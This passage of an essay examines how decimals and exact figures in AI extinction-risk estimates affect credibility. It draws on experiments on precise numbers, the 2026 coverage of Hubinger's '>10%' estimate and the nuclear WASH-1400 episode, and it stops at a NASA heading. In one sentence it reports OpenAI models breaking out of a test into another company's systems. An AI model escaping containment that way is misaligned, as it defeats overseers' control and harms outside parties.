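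All these effects were small. The number of decimals explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in believability and 0.4 percent of the variation in how large the risk felt. Even three decimals lowered average believability by just 0.13 standard deviations. One decimal (16.7 percent instead of 17) lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The large gap in exact recall arose mostly because four digits are harder to remember than one. With every version, nearly everyone remembered the figure to within half its true value.

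When people compared the two estimates directly, 80 percent found them equally believable, 11 percent found the one with fewer decimals more believable, and 9 percent chose the one with more. But when people saw a difference, they more often called the number with more decimals accurate (17 percent against 13) and scientific (20 against 11). This resembles the preciseness paradox, because the extra digits made the number seem more scientific but not more believable.

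Witteman and colleagues found no sign that the effect of decimals depended on people's comfort with numbers or fear of cancer. A longer questionnaire, which might have made the calculation seem more careful, didn't make the estimate significantly more believable.

Decimals could reduce belief in a warning about AI by more or less than they did in this experiment. Kidney cancer has plenty of cases to count, so people had good reason to accept an exact figure. If decimals slightly lowered belief even there, the congruence principle implies that they should lower it more when the subject is extinction. But the cancer figure came from a website. In Zhang and Schwarz's experiment with DVD prices, people drew inferences from an exact price when it came from a retailer but not when it came from a program, so a human expert's decimals might add authority, an effect that an experiment with an online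 calculator could not detect.

### A house for €978,781.63

Professionals reacted more strongly against exact numbers. In *The Too-Much-Precision Effect*, David Loschelder and his colleagues ran five bargaining experiments with 1,320 participants in total. In the first, 223 German estate agents and 230 people from other occupations read a detailed advertisement for a house and named the most they would pay. The asking price varied in precision from two exact digits (€980,000) to eight (such as €978,781.63).

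The most the amateurs would pay rose with each extra digit, from about €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight on the line that best fits their answers. The agents' answers fit a curve that rises from €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at five, then falls to €616,000 at eight. Some exactness helped the seller with the agents too, but eight digits led to a lower price than two.

Jewellers reacted in much the same way to the price of a diamond necklace. A third experiment, on the sale of a chemical plant, used only whole euros. Estate agents would pay an average of €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, but only €19.9 million when the seller asked for €25,748,637. The absurdity of adding cents to the price of a house therefore can't be the whole reason for the effect.

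Loschelder and colleagues explain the results by what buyers think of the seller. Amateurs assume that anyone who names such an exact price has worked it out, while professionals have probably learned that competent sellers don't open with prices like that, and conclude that this one doesn't know the trade. The buyers' ratings of the seller's competence fitted this explanation. The rival explanation, that exact prices make people adjust in smaller mental steps, predicts the same result for amateurs and professionals, and the exactness of buyers' counteroffers didn't support it.

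The fourth experiment tested the explanation by giving some buyers a reason for the exact price. The participants were 179 mechanics and car salespeople, who all considered the same used Peugeot. The mechanics knew cars but rarely sold them, while the salespeople typically negotiated more than a hundred sales a year.

| Seller's opening price | Most that mechanics would pay | Most that salespeople would pay |
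|---|---|---|
| Round (€28,000) | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| Fairly exact (such as €27,830) | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| Very exact (such as €27,837.63) | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| Very exact, with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

With the salespeople, the very exact price lost the seller about €3,000 compared with the fairly exact one, but giving a reason for the price recovered most of that. The seller said only that the price was an expert's appraisal corrected for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. Nobody could work out €27,837.63 from this, because the seller put no amount on any of the corrections. An explanation can therefore restore a speaker's reputation even when it doesn't justify the exact number.

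The evidence for a difference between amateurs and professionals is weaker than the evidence for the pattern within each group. In the first two experiments, the difference in curvature between the two groups' curves fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* also notes that the earlier research leaves unclear whether experts react as they do because they are experienced negotiators or because they know the prices in their trade.

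It is hard to say who counts as a professional on extinction. Forecasters and statisticians know how people arrive at such estimates and would recognize the decimal as a by-product of arithmetic. If they react like the estate agents, "16.7 percent" will damage a speaker's credibility most with the listeners best placed to judge the estimate, who may also advise governments and journalists. Most of the public would react more like the amateurs. A speaker who explains that 16.7 percent is one in six written as a percentage would probably lose little credibility with either audience, but would then have no reason to keep the decimal.

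### Exact speakers seem less likeable

Beltrama and colleagues found that giving an exact number can make a speaker seem slightly more competent but less likeable. In their first experiment, exact speakers averaged 4.37 out of 7 for being friendly, cool, laid-back and likeable, compared with 4.58 for speakers who said "about" or "around". In the second, people also rated exact speakers as more pedantic and uptight, at 3.85 compared with 3.59 for speakers who gave a plain round number and 3.49 for those who said "about".

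These differences are about as small as the gains in apparent competence, and which matters more depends on the setting. In the first experiment, exactness made a witness in court seem more competent but had no such effect for someone chatting with new colleagues. A researcher giving evidence to a parliamentary committee is in a position more like the witness's, whereas a relaxed podcast is closer to the chat with colleagues.

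In their first experiment, Beltrama and colleagues wrote scenes in which the speaker could plausibly know the exact value. Listeners might think a commuter fussy for reporting 49 minutes, but they wouldn't accuse the commuter of making the number up, because a commuter can time a train. People who quote exact extinction probabilities face that more serious accusation, which this work doesn't measure.

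### Yampolskiy's eight nines

Roman Yampolskiy's estimates look more like overreaching than those of any other prominent figure in the debate. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* counts both the end and the enslavement of humanity as doom, while TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports the same number as the chance that humanity is wiped out. Business Insider reports that he put the risk at 99.9 percent within a hundred years. At 99.999999 percent, humanity has a 1 in 100 million chance of escape, and at 99.9 percent it has a 1 in 1,000 chance. To move from the lower figure to the higher, a person would need evidence about 100,000 times as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it isn't.

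In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, the host quoted 99.99 percent and asked Yampolskiy whether a couple of nines were missing. "Keep adding nines," he replied, explaining that he keeps meeting people whose p(doom) rests on reasons independent of his own, and that each one logically adds another nine. He may have been half joking, but the arithmetic works if the reasons are independent. If there are eight independent routes to doom and humanity has a 10 percent chance of escaping each, its chance of escaping all eight is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million, which puts p(doom) at exactly 99.999999 percent.

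The argument fails if the reasons share an assumption. If all eight require people to build a superintelligent AI, and there is a 1 percent chance that nobody builds one within the period, then the probability of doom is at most 99 percent, rather than 99.999999 percent, however many further reasons are added.

The congruence principle implies that such a number will make Yampolskiy less credible, and the reactions of the estate agents and car salespeople suggest the same. According to Business Insider, his reason is that survival depends on people writing highly complex software with no bugs for a hundred years, which he thinks unlikely because no AI model has been completely safe so far. In the car experiment, a reason was enough even though it didn't produce the exact digits. But the salespeople accepted that a used Peugeot was worth something over €20,000, whereas most of Yampolskiy's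 listeners will dispute that doom is nearly certain, and a reason for the last few nines won't settle that.

Many people may take the nines to mean "certain" rather than read them as a measurement. In the podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Lex Fridman dropped the decimals and introduced Yampolskiy's view as an "almost 100% chance". Research on the word "certain" may therefore be more relevant than research on decimals. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 people, who often trusted a plain statement more than the same statement with a claim of certainty added. In one study, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. When asked who seemed more confident, 58 percent of participants chose the man who hadn't mentioned certainty.

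Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people don't usually vouch for a fact unless somebody might doubt it, so a claim of certainty shows that the matter is disputed and that the speaker is making a judgement. By this reasoning, "AI will kill us all" would sound more confident than "there is a 99.999999 percent chance that AI will kill us all". The effect may be weaker for claims about extinction, because listeners already know that people disagree about it.

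TechRadar contrasts Yampolskiy's number with Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent. Taken literally, LeCun's estimate means he is more than 99.99 percent sure that humanity will escape extinction, which is as extreme as the figure the Info-Tech host put to Yampolskiy. People may find LeCun's number less presumptuous because it agrees with what most people expect and because "0.01" looks small. None of the experiments compared a near-certain warning with an equally near-certain reassurance.

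### "16 percent" and "about one in six"

The case against "16 percent" is much weaker. It has no decimals, so it has whatever advantage whole numbers had in the cancer experiment. Witteman and colleagues didn't compare a number such as 16 with a rounder one such as 15 or 20. Beltrama and colleagues compared 49 with 50, and their results suggest that "16 percent" would make a speaker seem slightly more competent, less warm and more pedantic than "about one in six". Each difference would be a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale.

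"One in six" and "16 percent" also differ in form, which could matter more than their precision. Witteman and colleagues cite a study in which people thought a cancer that "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" was riskier than one that "kills 24.14 out of 100", although the second is almost twice as deadly. Similarly, some people might picture one person in six dying when they hear "one in six" but not when they hear "16 percent". If an experiment found that the fraction was more alarming or more believable, the reason might have nothing to do with false precision.

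A speaker can't avoid the problem by using a word instead of a number, either. In his lecture, Teigen describes a study in which people saw a chart of the possible costs of a road. The middle band, from 100 to 110 million dollars, had a 16 percent chance, and 79 percent of people called it likely. Each end of the chart also had a 16 percent chance, but few people called those costs likely. Extinction is at the far end of what people imagine AI might do, so many would probably call a 16 percent chance of it "not likely".

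People who give two decimals are in a worse position. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* follows an essay published just over a year earlier, in which the same writer gave 3.38 percent. Two decimals imply precision to a hundredth of a percentage point, but the estimate moved by 14 points, about 1,400 times as much. A reader who sees both titles can tell that the decimals meant little, without knowing anything about AI. Someone who went from "about 3 percent" to "about 17 percent" would have changed their mind just as much but would look less foolish.

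None of these experiments asked people about an event that has never happened. A direct test would give people the same warning from the same researcher, with the risk stated as "16.7 percent", "17 percent" or "about one in six", and ask some how believable it was and others how sceptical they were. If one decimal place matters as little as it did for kidney cancer, researchers would need about 2,000 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

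## How listeners who already doubt AI risk claims take an exact number

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, and many people who responded already doubted such warnings.

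Coxon gives a deadline but no probability in the posts that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes. The 10 percent was Hubinger's, although many people have since attributed it to Coxon. Because Hubinger wasn't repeating a number from Coxon, readers had more reason to think his own estimate was close to 10 percent.

Other insiders supported Coxon without giving a number. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Warnings without a number can also change when they are retold. Chivers's headline refers to extinction, but in the passage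 that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes, Christiano made the less severe claim that "most people could die".

### How "more than 10 percent" became "10 percent by 2030"

Hubinger's estimate had four parts: a minimum, a number, a deadline and a speaker. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept all four, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out the deadline. Three other headlines changed more:

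- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than". The summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's sentence.
- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, kept Hubinger's ten years but omitted the probability and credited the researcher who had quit.
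- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and credited Coxon with both, although the summary below the headline gives Hubinger's estimate correctly.

| Headline | Probability | Deadline | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | more than 10% | 10 years | Anthropic safety researcher |
| CBS News | more than 10% | none | Anthropic researcher |
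| Maxwell | 10% | 10 years | Anthropic researcher |
| Leong | none | 2036 | the researcher who quit |
| Chen | 10% | 2030 | Coxon |

Four of the five headlines kept the 10, three kept the ten-year deadline and only two kept "more than", but five headlines are too few to show what most readers saw. Shendruk's article also moves the deadline to 2030.

Changing the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the estimate if the danger is spread evenly over ten years, because a 10 percent chance for the decade would then mean about 1 percent a year, or 4.4 percent by the end of 2030. The exaggeration is larger if most of the danger comes later, as Hubinger may well think. Manx Radio reports that he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about a future superintelligence. A reader who saw only the number and the date could easily have thought he meant the chatbots people use now.

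Tom's Hardware joked below its headline that the odds were "just slightly less" than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. The joke makes sense only if "more than 10 percent" means a little over 10, as people usually interpret such a minimum.

### Alarm, marketing or a hunch

According to Axios, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard it as a safety warning. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had responded by calling the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

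Many others saw Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder or fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead. Benthall also remarked on the post's timing.

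Coxon had expected this charge and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't clear Hubinger of the charge, since he still worked there. It also doesn't answer critics such as Gold and Shendruk, who think the number has no basis, because a sincere person can still be guessing.

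Two journalists criticized Coxon's post as vague, but neither objected to the 10 percent. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the post offered no emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini still welcomes the warning, and thinks that Coxon's confidence and Hubinger's quick agreement made the danger seem more serious.

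Security specialists compared the danger with problems they already knew. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, who declined to predict the future. He suggested starting with better security, because the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. A Slashdot commenter dismissed the subject as a distraction from the electricity, water and clean air that data centres use up.

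The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent and threaten humanity, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he accepts that the researchers believe their own warnings. He argues that if they really think they are building something that could kill everyone, they should not continue, and the public should be angry. He wants the companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. The warning led him to support restrictions, though it did not persuade him that extinction was likely.

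Most of these doubters would have reacted the same way to "about one in ten" or "a real chance", because they disputed the speakers' motives, evidence or priorities. Only the critics who called the number made up objected to the number itself, and they wouldn't have accepted a rounder one either.

### Anthropic's replies

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He also published a plan to keep building AI. Later in September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a hostile account, says that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high".

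A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He would probably seem much less worried to someone who heard only the phrase than to someone who heard only the number. Neither reply made clear whether Hubinger's 10 percent was the company's view or one employee's opinion. Hall asked Hubinger, Coxon and Anthropic for comment, and none responded.

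### Did the number change anyone's mind?

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg shows that earlier warnings reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. A percentage can't explain the difference, because Coxon's quoted posts don't contain one, and Hinton's odds of 10 to 20 percent in 2023 had less effect. Hubinger's reply, which did include a number, may have helped the story spread, but he also held a senior position and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

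Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, so Coxon had a more receptive audience than Leike did. Coxon may also have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

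Polls taken before and after the posts seem to show fear rising quickly.

| Date | What Americans told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | They fear AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Reported 30 September 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes. The second is in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and the third in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each is ten points higher than the last, but the polls measured different things. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the "concerned" figure would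 probably have been higher than the "likely" one even if nobody had changed their mind.

Two other reports also say that most Americans took the danger seriously that month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, though this may come from the same poll that Common Dreams reported. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a similar result from a Politico poll. But eleven months before Hubinger's post, a majority had already called the destruction of humanity likely.

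Liberals and conservatives have diverged since 2023 in their concern about AI ending humanity. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap between the parties in a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

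None of these polls can isolate the effect of the number. People who followed the story heard about the resignation, the share sale and the 10 percent figure together, and the liberals could have changed their minds at any time in three years.

### How one number can divide an audience

A small model shows how the same figure could raise one listener's trust and lower another's. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker is either informed or a pretender, someone who claims knowledge they don't have. Trust is the probability the listener gives to "informed". When the speaker states an exact figure, the listener should update that probability by Bayes' rule:

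new odds = old odds × (chance that an informed speaker would give an exact figure ÷ chance that a pretender would)

Suppose a listener is 80 percent sure that a speaker is informed, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the listener thinks nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, they might expect exact figures three times as often from pretenders as from informed speakers. Hearing an exact figure would then reduce the odds to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. A listener who thinks the chance can be calculated might expect exact figures three times as often from informed speakers, because they would have done the calculation. For that listener, hearing one would triple the odds.

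| Listener's view | Trust starts at 80% | Trust starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can calculate the chance | falls to 57% | falls to 8% |
| An expert can calculate the chance | rises to 92% | rises to 43% |

However much two listeners differ in their trust of a speaker, an exact number moves their trust in opposite directions only if they disagree about whether the chance of extinction can be calculated. If the trusting listener thinks an expert can calculate it and the doubter thinks nobody can, their trust ends up at 92 and 8 percent, further apart than it began. If their views are swapped, it ends up at 57 and 43 percent, and they almost agree about the speaker.

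Many people won't have a firm view about whether anyone can calculate the chance of extinction. Suppose two listeners think it equally likely that someone can and that nobody can, but one thinks the speaker is 80 percent likely to be informed and the other, a doubter, thinks 20 percent. An informed speaker gives an exact figure 60 percent of the time if the chance can be calculated and 20 percent of the time if it can't. For a pretender, those rates are 20 percent and 60 percent. Hearing an exact figure then leaves both listeners' trust in the speaker unchanged but changes their view of the subject. The trusting listener now thinks it 65 percent likely that the chance can be calculated, because someone who probably knows the field has given an exact figure. The doubter now thinks it only 35 percent likely, believing that the speaker is probably a pretender and that pretenders give exact figures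 mostly when nobody can check them.

This affects how they hear the next expert. If their trust in a second speaker also starts at 80 and 20 percent, and that speaker also gives an exact figure, the trusting listener's trust rises to 84 percent and the doubter's falls to 16. They diverge even though they started with the same opinion about whether anyone could calculate the chance. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows more generally that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still move apart if they hold different background beliefs about what the evidence means.

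Listeners also judge the speaker by the claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found that people spontaneously changed their view of a source's reliability depending on how expected its claim was. People also gave a claim more weight when the source seemed reliable. A warning about extinction therefore makes the speaker seem less reliable to someone who already thinks extinction is far-fetched.

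Suppose informed speakers warn only if the danger is serious, while pretenders warn half the time regardless. Two listeners both start with 80 percent trust in the speaker, but an undecided listener puts the chance of serious danger at 50 percent and a doubter puts it at 5 percent. The table shows each listener's trust in the speaker after a warning, followed by their belief that the danger is serious. It assumes that when a warning is given in words, only its content affects whether listeners think the speaker is informed.

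| Form of the warning | Undecided: trust / belief | Doubter: trust / belief |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 80% / 90% | 29% / 32% |
| Exact figure, listener thinks nobody can calculate it | 57% / 79% | 12% / 16% |
| Exact figure, listener thinks an expert can calculate it | 92% / 96% | 55% / 57% |

The claim itself causes most of the doubter's loss of trust. A warning in words reduces by a factor of ten the doubter's odds that the speaker is informed, and an exact figure reduces them by another factor of three. Even so, the doubter ends up more worried than before in every case, because the speaker might be informed.

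A factor of three is probably too large for real audiences. In the cancer experiment by Witteman and colleagues, decimals made very little difference to belief, and Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is not very exact. With a factor of 1.5, trust would fall only from 80 percent to 73, or from 20 percent to 14. The model also groups people who deceive with people who are honestly mistaken, as "pretenders". Newport thought the researchers were sincere but wrong, while people who suspected marketing doubted their honesty. Exact numbers are unlikely to impress this second group, since in the experiments by Zhang and Schwarz they impressed people only when the speaker seemed honest.

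An experimenter could test the model by asking people whether anyone can calculate the chance of extinction, then showing them Hubinger's warning with or without the number. If the model is right, the number will raise trust among people who say yes and lower it among those who say no. An experimenter who left out the first question might find an average effect near zero and wrongly conclude that the number made no difference.

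Speakers can also give doubters arguments they can check for themselves. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about extinction by AI. In January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he began to take the danger more seriously after reading the arguments on the other side and learning the details of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. He came to see his earlier objections as ones that people think of when they first consider the subject, and that others had replied to long before. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

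### Ranges and motivated readers

A range claims less knowledge than a single figure, but it also lets people in a divided audience choose the part they like. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues report two studies of how people interpret a numerical range that doesn't show which of its values are most likely. People's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for people's skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, so misunderstanding of the figures doesn't fully explain it. It weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

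For AI, this suggests that a worried listener who hears Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent may remember something near 50, while a sceptic remembers something near 5. Both could then quote Legg to support what they already thought. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent leaves less room for such different readings, while Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit.

Speakers can reduce this freedom by adding a central figure, which also made people trust a range more in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The studies by Dieckmann and colleagues had a correct interpretation to explain, but with an extinction probability, speakers can explain only their own beliefs. A sceptic may accept that explanation as a description of the speaker's opinion but not of the danger.

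A speaker who gives a range is therefore likely to lose little trust among sceptics, but may not change their minds. Even the low end of Hinton's range is a 10 percent chance of extinction, and accepting it would be a large concession for sceptics who began at 0.1 percent, so they are more likely to reject the whole range. Hinton could include their estimate by lowering the bottom of his range to 0.1 percent, but he would no longer be reporting his own opinion unless he thought that figure plausible.

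## Credibility after catastrophe estimates in nuclear power, spaceflight and swine flu

In laboratory studies, people rate a speaker a few minutes after seeing a number. But an agency that publishes a catastrophe estimate has to defend it for years, while critics check the calculations and accidents happen or don't. In the best-documented example, from nuclear power, American officials published a very small accident probability in 1975 and disowned it just over three years later.

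### One chance in five billion

In 1957 a US government study estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that such accidents were very unlikely. By the early 1970s engineers had a method for this, the fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the equipment failures and human mistakes that could combine to cause it. If they knew how often each part failed, they could calculate the probability of the disaster.

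Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to direct the study. According to a 2016 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), he warned an official that the results might be quite inaccurate for lack of data. The official thought they might have to learn by trying.

The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, in 1975, the year it took over as regulator. The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with other causes of death.

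| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The first three figures came from counting deaths, but the last had to be calculated because no commercial reactor in the United States had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity. According to notes under the summary's graphs, the nuclear probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. Applying that factor to the figure in the table gives a range from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 25 billion.

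Officials made the estimates sound even firmer. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Anyone can check that the chance of four of a kind in a five-card hand is 1 in 4,165. Critics objected that a reactor estimate was far less certain.

The estimate "one in five billion" has only one significant figure. If it was falsely precise, that was because it specified five billion rather than just an order of magnitude.

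### What the reviewers found

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave "a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions". The NRC appointed seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The reviewers thought a factor of five was too small but said they couldn't produce a better figure in the time they had. They also couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

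Their plainest example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and took the chance of one rod failing as 1 in 10,000. In an optimistic model, the rods failed independently, so the chance was 1 in 10,000 multiplied by itself three times, or 10⁻¹². In a pessimistic model, every hundredth failure of one rod brought down all three, which gave 10⁻⁶. The team then took the geometric mean of the two:

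√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The answer of one in a billion hid a million-fold gap between the two guesses behind it, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². It was their geometric mean. Their ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. Nothing known about control rods favoured one kind of average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Real events allowed a partial check of the study's estimates. During a test at a German reactor of American design, operators found that the shutdown system didn't work. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, NRC staff calculated a probability of shutdown failure four to five times as high as the study's.

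Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the failures are unrelated. Three independent failures that each have a 1 in 100 chance will coincide one time in a million, but a fire can cause all three at once. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, including 628 that were important to safety.

Other errors raised the estimate. Rasmussen's team had given operators little credit for being able to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry did when they saved the reactor. Cautious assumptions borrowed from safety regulation also raised some of the probabilities. The team had examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others, which could have shifted the estimate in either direction.

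Lewis and colleagues called subjective probabilities necessary and compared them to the odds on a horse race, but they wanted each one labelled as a judgement and made by someone with experience of similar events. Rasmussen's team had guessed at individual steps towards a meltdown rather than at its overall probability. The reviewers worried most about steps with which nobody had any experience, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. A single figure for human extinction fails this test, and so do the last steps of Carlsmith's estimate, because nobody has seen an AI system disempower humanity.

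Where data were scarce, the reviewers preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. They disliked the executive summary most. Its comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, as a footnote explained. Several reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the figures themselves "early fatalities", but the team hadn't done so.

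### Withdrawal and return

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary (Stephen Lewis, 1979). The commissioners no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, although the agency's chairman had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" in 1975. They supported wider use of the method wherever the data were good enough.

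*The Washington Post* reported that the NRC had called the study unreliable, and *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the withdrawal as a "psychological boost" for opponents of nuclear power and said the government had been "peddling" reassurance. The estimate had influenced public argument more than licensing. When NRC staff searched their files for uses of the study, they found many mentions but only three that needed reconsidering.

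On 28 March, less than ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident revived probabilistic risk assessment, which the agency's historian Tom Wellock jokes had been dead "for two months" in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Before 1975, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team then found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than people had thought. Months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this finding. At Three Mile Island, a small leak and a series of mistakes destroyed the reactor.

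The team's analysis had pointed to the right kind of danger, though it hadn't predicted the accident itself. It contained no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed, and the team had studied a different make of plant. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more analysis of this kind. Wellock thinks the method improved once nobody was using it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. Engineers could use it to find a plant's weakest parts, which depends much more on the relative size of the risks than on their absolute size.

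The NRC also changed how it presented the results. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a 1990 study of five plants, gives ranges for the frequency of core damage, and the top of most ranges is ten to a hundred times the bottom. The notes advise caution about any frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, because the analysts might have missed something.

Nobody has shown that the 1975 estimate was too low. Three Mile Island exposed the public to little radiation, so it didn't contradict an estimate of deaths. The 1990 study's median frequencies of core damage for the two original plants were lower than those from 1975, partly because the owners had made the plants safer. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel, later judged the original accident frequencies "more or less right". The NRC had lost credibility because it claimed to know the probability to within a factor of five, which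 makes this the clearest case of harm from false precision.

It is harder to say how much harm the withdrawn summary did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a review of Wellock's book on the subject, American support for nuclear power stood at 70 to 80 percent in the early 1970s and fell below 40 percent after Three Mile Island. The partial meltdown there probably accounts for much more of that fall than the summary does. The study's reputation recovered, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes it as the seminal document of its field.

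### NASA's 1 in 100,000

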